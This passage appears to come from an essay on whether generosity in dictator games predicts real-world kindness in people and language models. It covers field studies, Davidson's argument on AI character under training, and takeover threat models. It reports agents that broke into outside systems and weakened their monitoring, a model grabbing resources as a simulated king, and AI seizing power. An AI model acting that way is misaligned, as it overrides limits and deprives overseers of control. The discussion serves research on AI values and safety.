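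A Dutch experiment had a very different result. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, put transparent envelopes into the mailboxes of 40 households in Tilburg, as if misdelivered. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer at the local university. About half of the households sent the envelope on. Students and other residents who knew they were in an experiment did so at similar rates, but with 40 people in each group, Stoop could have detected only large differences.

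The envelope, however, had someone else's name on it, so keeping the money was closer to theft than to declining to share a windfall. Together, the two experiments fit the pattern in List's results, in which people are much more reluctant to take what belongs to others than eager to give.

These experiments compare groups, so they can't show whether the same individuals who give in the laboratory also behave well outside it. Franzen and Pointner (2012) tested this in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*. A few weeks after a dictator game, they sent 27 players a letter that seemed to be from a grandmother to her grandchild, with a €10 note inside. The 14 who returned it had given an average of €3.36 in the game, compared with €1.62 for the rest. A second study, with a two-year gap, had a similar result. The samples were small, and the difference in the first study was only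 borderline significant.

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. The same people played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, then faced staged situations where they could give money or help someone. Their behavior in the games did not explain what they did in those situations or what they reported having done in the past.

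One reason may be that a single choice is a noisy measure. Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023) recorded people's helpful acts for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but combining many acts and many rounds made the predictions much better.

A standard formula in statistics explains why this happens. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

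true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the act),

where reliability is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.6, and that one round of a game has a reliability of 0.3 and one helpful act a reliability of 0.1. The observed correlation is then only about 0.10. Averaging seven rounds and 14 acts raises the reliabilities to 0.75 and 0.61, and the observed correlation to about 0.41.

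In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) say it is still largely unresolved whether these games predict real behavior, partly because researchers have never agreed on which behavior the games should predict. Of the dictator game papers they reviewed in leading economics journals, 78% linked the game to a real setting, but the settings ranged from charity and taxation to military action.

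Studies of language models also leave open whether giving in games predicts behavior outside them, and few have tested it. A study modeled on Navarro-Martínez and Wang's would measure many models across dozens of games and dozens of ordinary tasks, then check whether the models that give more in the games also treat people better in the tasks.

### Whether kindness would survive more training

Even if a current model has a generous disposition, its successors will be trained differently and may lose it. Tom Davidson gives reasons for some optimism in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note from the organization Forethought. He argues that today's models are already kinder, more honest and more selfless than most people, and that this follows from how they learn.

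Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from it. Models learn from text full of selfishness and cruelty, but the people who rate their answers in post-training reward them only for appearing kind and helpful. Developers can watch a model far more closely than a society can watch its members, and can read some of its reasoning. Davidson expects developers to reward good behavior in AI on a scale no human has experienced.

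An equal split can make a model appear kind without showing that it is kind. Davidson accepts that developers may increasingly reward very capable models for tricking them. He also worries more specifically about training for economic output. As developers run short of internet text, they may train agents mostly in automated environments, where a program scores whether the agent completed a piece of software or won a game. Such scores reward traits that make an agent productive, and he lists using resources well, worrying about deadlines, and avoiding anything that isn't strictly necessary for the task among them.

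That last trait would be bad for a powerless partner, because giving to someone who can neither repay nor punish is almost never necessary for a task. An agent that had learned to treat gifts as waste could stop giving without becoming hostile.

Davidson thinks the result would depend on the agent's work. Agents in counseling or education might get a lot of training in kindness, while agents in logistics or engineering might get very little. He suggests training a software agent inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and where developers sometimes assess how it treated them. He still expects systems with some training in kindness to care about it somewhat.

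Critics in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* are less hopeful. One agrees that Davidson could be right if developers trained models only on text and a little human feedback, but expects much more training that rewards results, as OpenAI used for o1. Another commenter replies that the training data still matters most, so developers who control the data can control the models' values. This is less reassuring if competition pushes developers toward data that rewards output.

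Another critic objects that Davidson compares people who face temptations with models that don't. People also talk more kindly than they act, and AI agents with similar opportunities and incentives might behave much as people do. GPT-4o fits this description fairly well. It shared equally in dictator games but took nearly everything in its last month as a simulated king. Someone replies in the thread that AI faces stronger pressure to behave well, because one model's misconduct damages the reputation of its developer and of millions of copies. But that reason is strategic, and it would disappear once a system no longer needed its developer or its customers.

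The critics also doubt that anyone could detect selfishness in a system much smarter than its overseers. The same reply suggests that people could work up to such a system in steps, using trusted systems at about human level to check slightly more capable ones, but nobody has shown that this works all the way up.

The deepest disagreement is about what training teaches. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things that humans would recognize, because humans and AI divide the world into similar concepts. A critic points out that networks trained by reward often learn something other than what their trainers intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumors learned to identify rulers. Another commenter answers that this shows only that a system may learn the wrong goal, not that the goal will be alien, since a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The critic accepts the point, but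 expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognize.

*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, is more pessimistic. It compares training to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who mostly care about things that used to go along with it. In the same way, an AI trained to care about people might end up valuing a strange variant of care. It might keep people alive against their will, or give a final generation a comfortable home and keep the rest of the universe for itself.

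The dictator game has a small version of this problem. Training that rewards equal splits could teach a model concern for recipients or a preference for the number 50, and GPT-3.5 seems to have learned something closer to the second. A system with that preference and real power might divide things equally without regard for whether the recipients were better off.

There is little direct evidence on how training changes generosity. Li and Shirado's reasoning models still shared, but they gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts, which fits Davidson's worry about training that rewards results. This could mean that a generous disposition weakened but survived, or only that the models treated the game more like a math problem.

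### When the power is real

People become less generous when more is at stake, as in the Bangladeshi villages that Lehtinen describes. *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* also finds that the stakes strongly affect how much people share. Language models often give the same share whatever the amount in the prompt, but they have no more to lose when the prompt mentions $10,000 than when it mentions $10.

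However, a very powerful system might lose little by sharing. If its utility were the natural logarithm of its resources, giving up 1% of them would always lower its utility by about 0.01, however much it owned. For a system with vast resources, 1% could be enough to support everyone alive. People would therefore need much less than an equal split from such a system, and the more useful figure from the games is how often a model gives nothing.

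An agent may not share even when it would lose little by doing so. A commenter in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* uses the same logarithmic model to describe people. Each extra dollar matters less to them but never stops mattering, and those with far more than they need still don't often share much of it with strangers. An AI system might instead value every unit of computing power equally, for example if it wanted to run as many calculations as possible. Giving up a unit would then matter just as much to it no matter how many it had.

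How a system came to power also matters. In an experiment, the researcher decides who plays the dictator, but elsewhere power may go to whoever seizes it. Davidson warns that an AI that takes over is unlikely to be a typical one. For example, suppose that scores for moral character follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0 for people and 1 for AI systems, and a standard deviation of 1 for people and 2 for AI systems. If anyone who scores below −1 would seize power, 16% of each group would do so. The AI systems that seized power would average about −2.1, which is worse than the −1.5 or so for the people who did, even though AI systems have better character on average.

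Davidson considers this picture too simple, because whether a system seizes power probably depends more on its respect for law and cooperation than on how good its goals are. An AI could have fairly kind goals and still take over to pursue them. He leans toward thinking this would be less bad than a takeover by a person, since people who seize power tend to be unusually self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic. Average gifts in a dictator game cannot settle this, because they measure how models typically behave when a prompt gives them power.

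In 2026, autonomous agents broke into outside computer systems and weakened the monitoring meant to keep them in check. These incidents don't measure generosity, because nobody had given the agents something of their own to share with a person who could not respond. The incidents are more direct evidence of whether agents respect limits. An agent could be generous or ungenerous whether or not it obeys the rules.

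The ordinary work of deployed agents might provide better evidence, and would be the nearest equivalent to Stoop's envelopes. Developers could search their records for cases in which an agent had some freedom in how it did a job and could have spared a stranger some trouble with a little extra effort. A scheduling agent, for instance, might choose between two times that suit its client equally well, one of which forces a cleaner to make a second trip. If choosing the kinder time took a few more steps, the agent's decision would show something about how it treats people who will never know it had a choice.

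To judge an agent's generosity from its records, developers would have to choose cases in which the client had clearly let the agent decide whether to give. A well-trained agent should refuse to give away its client's money without permission, however kind the motive, so an agent that never gives could be obedient rather than selfish.
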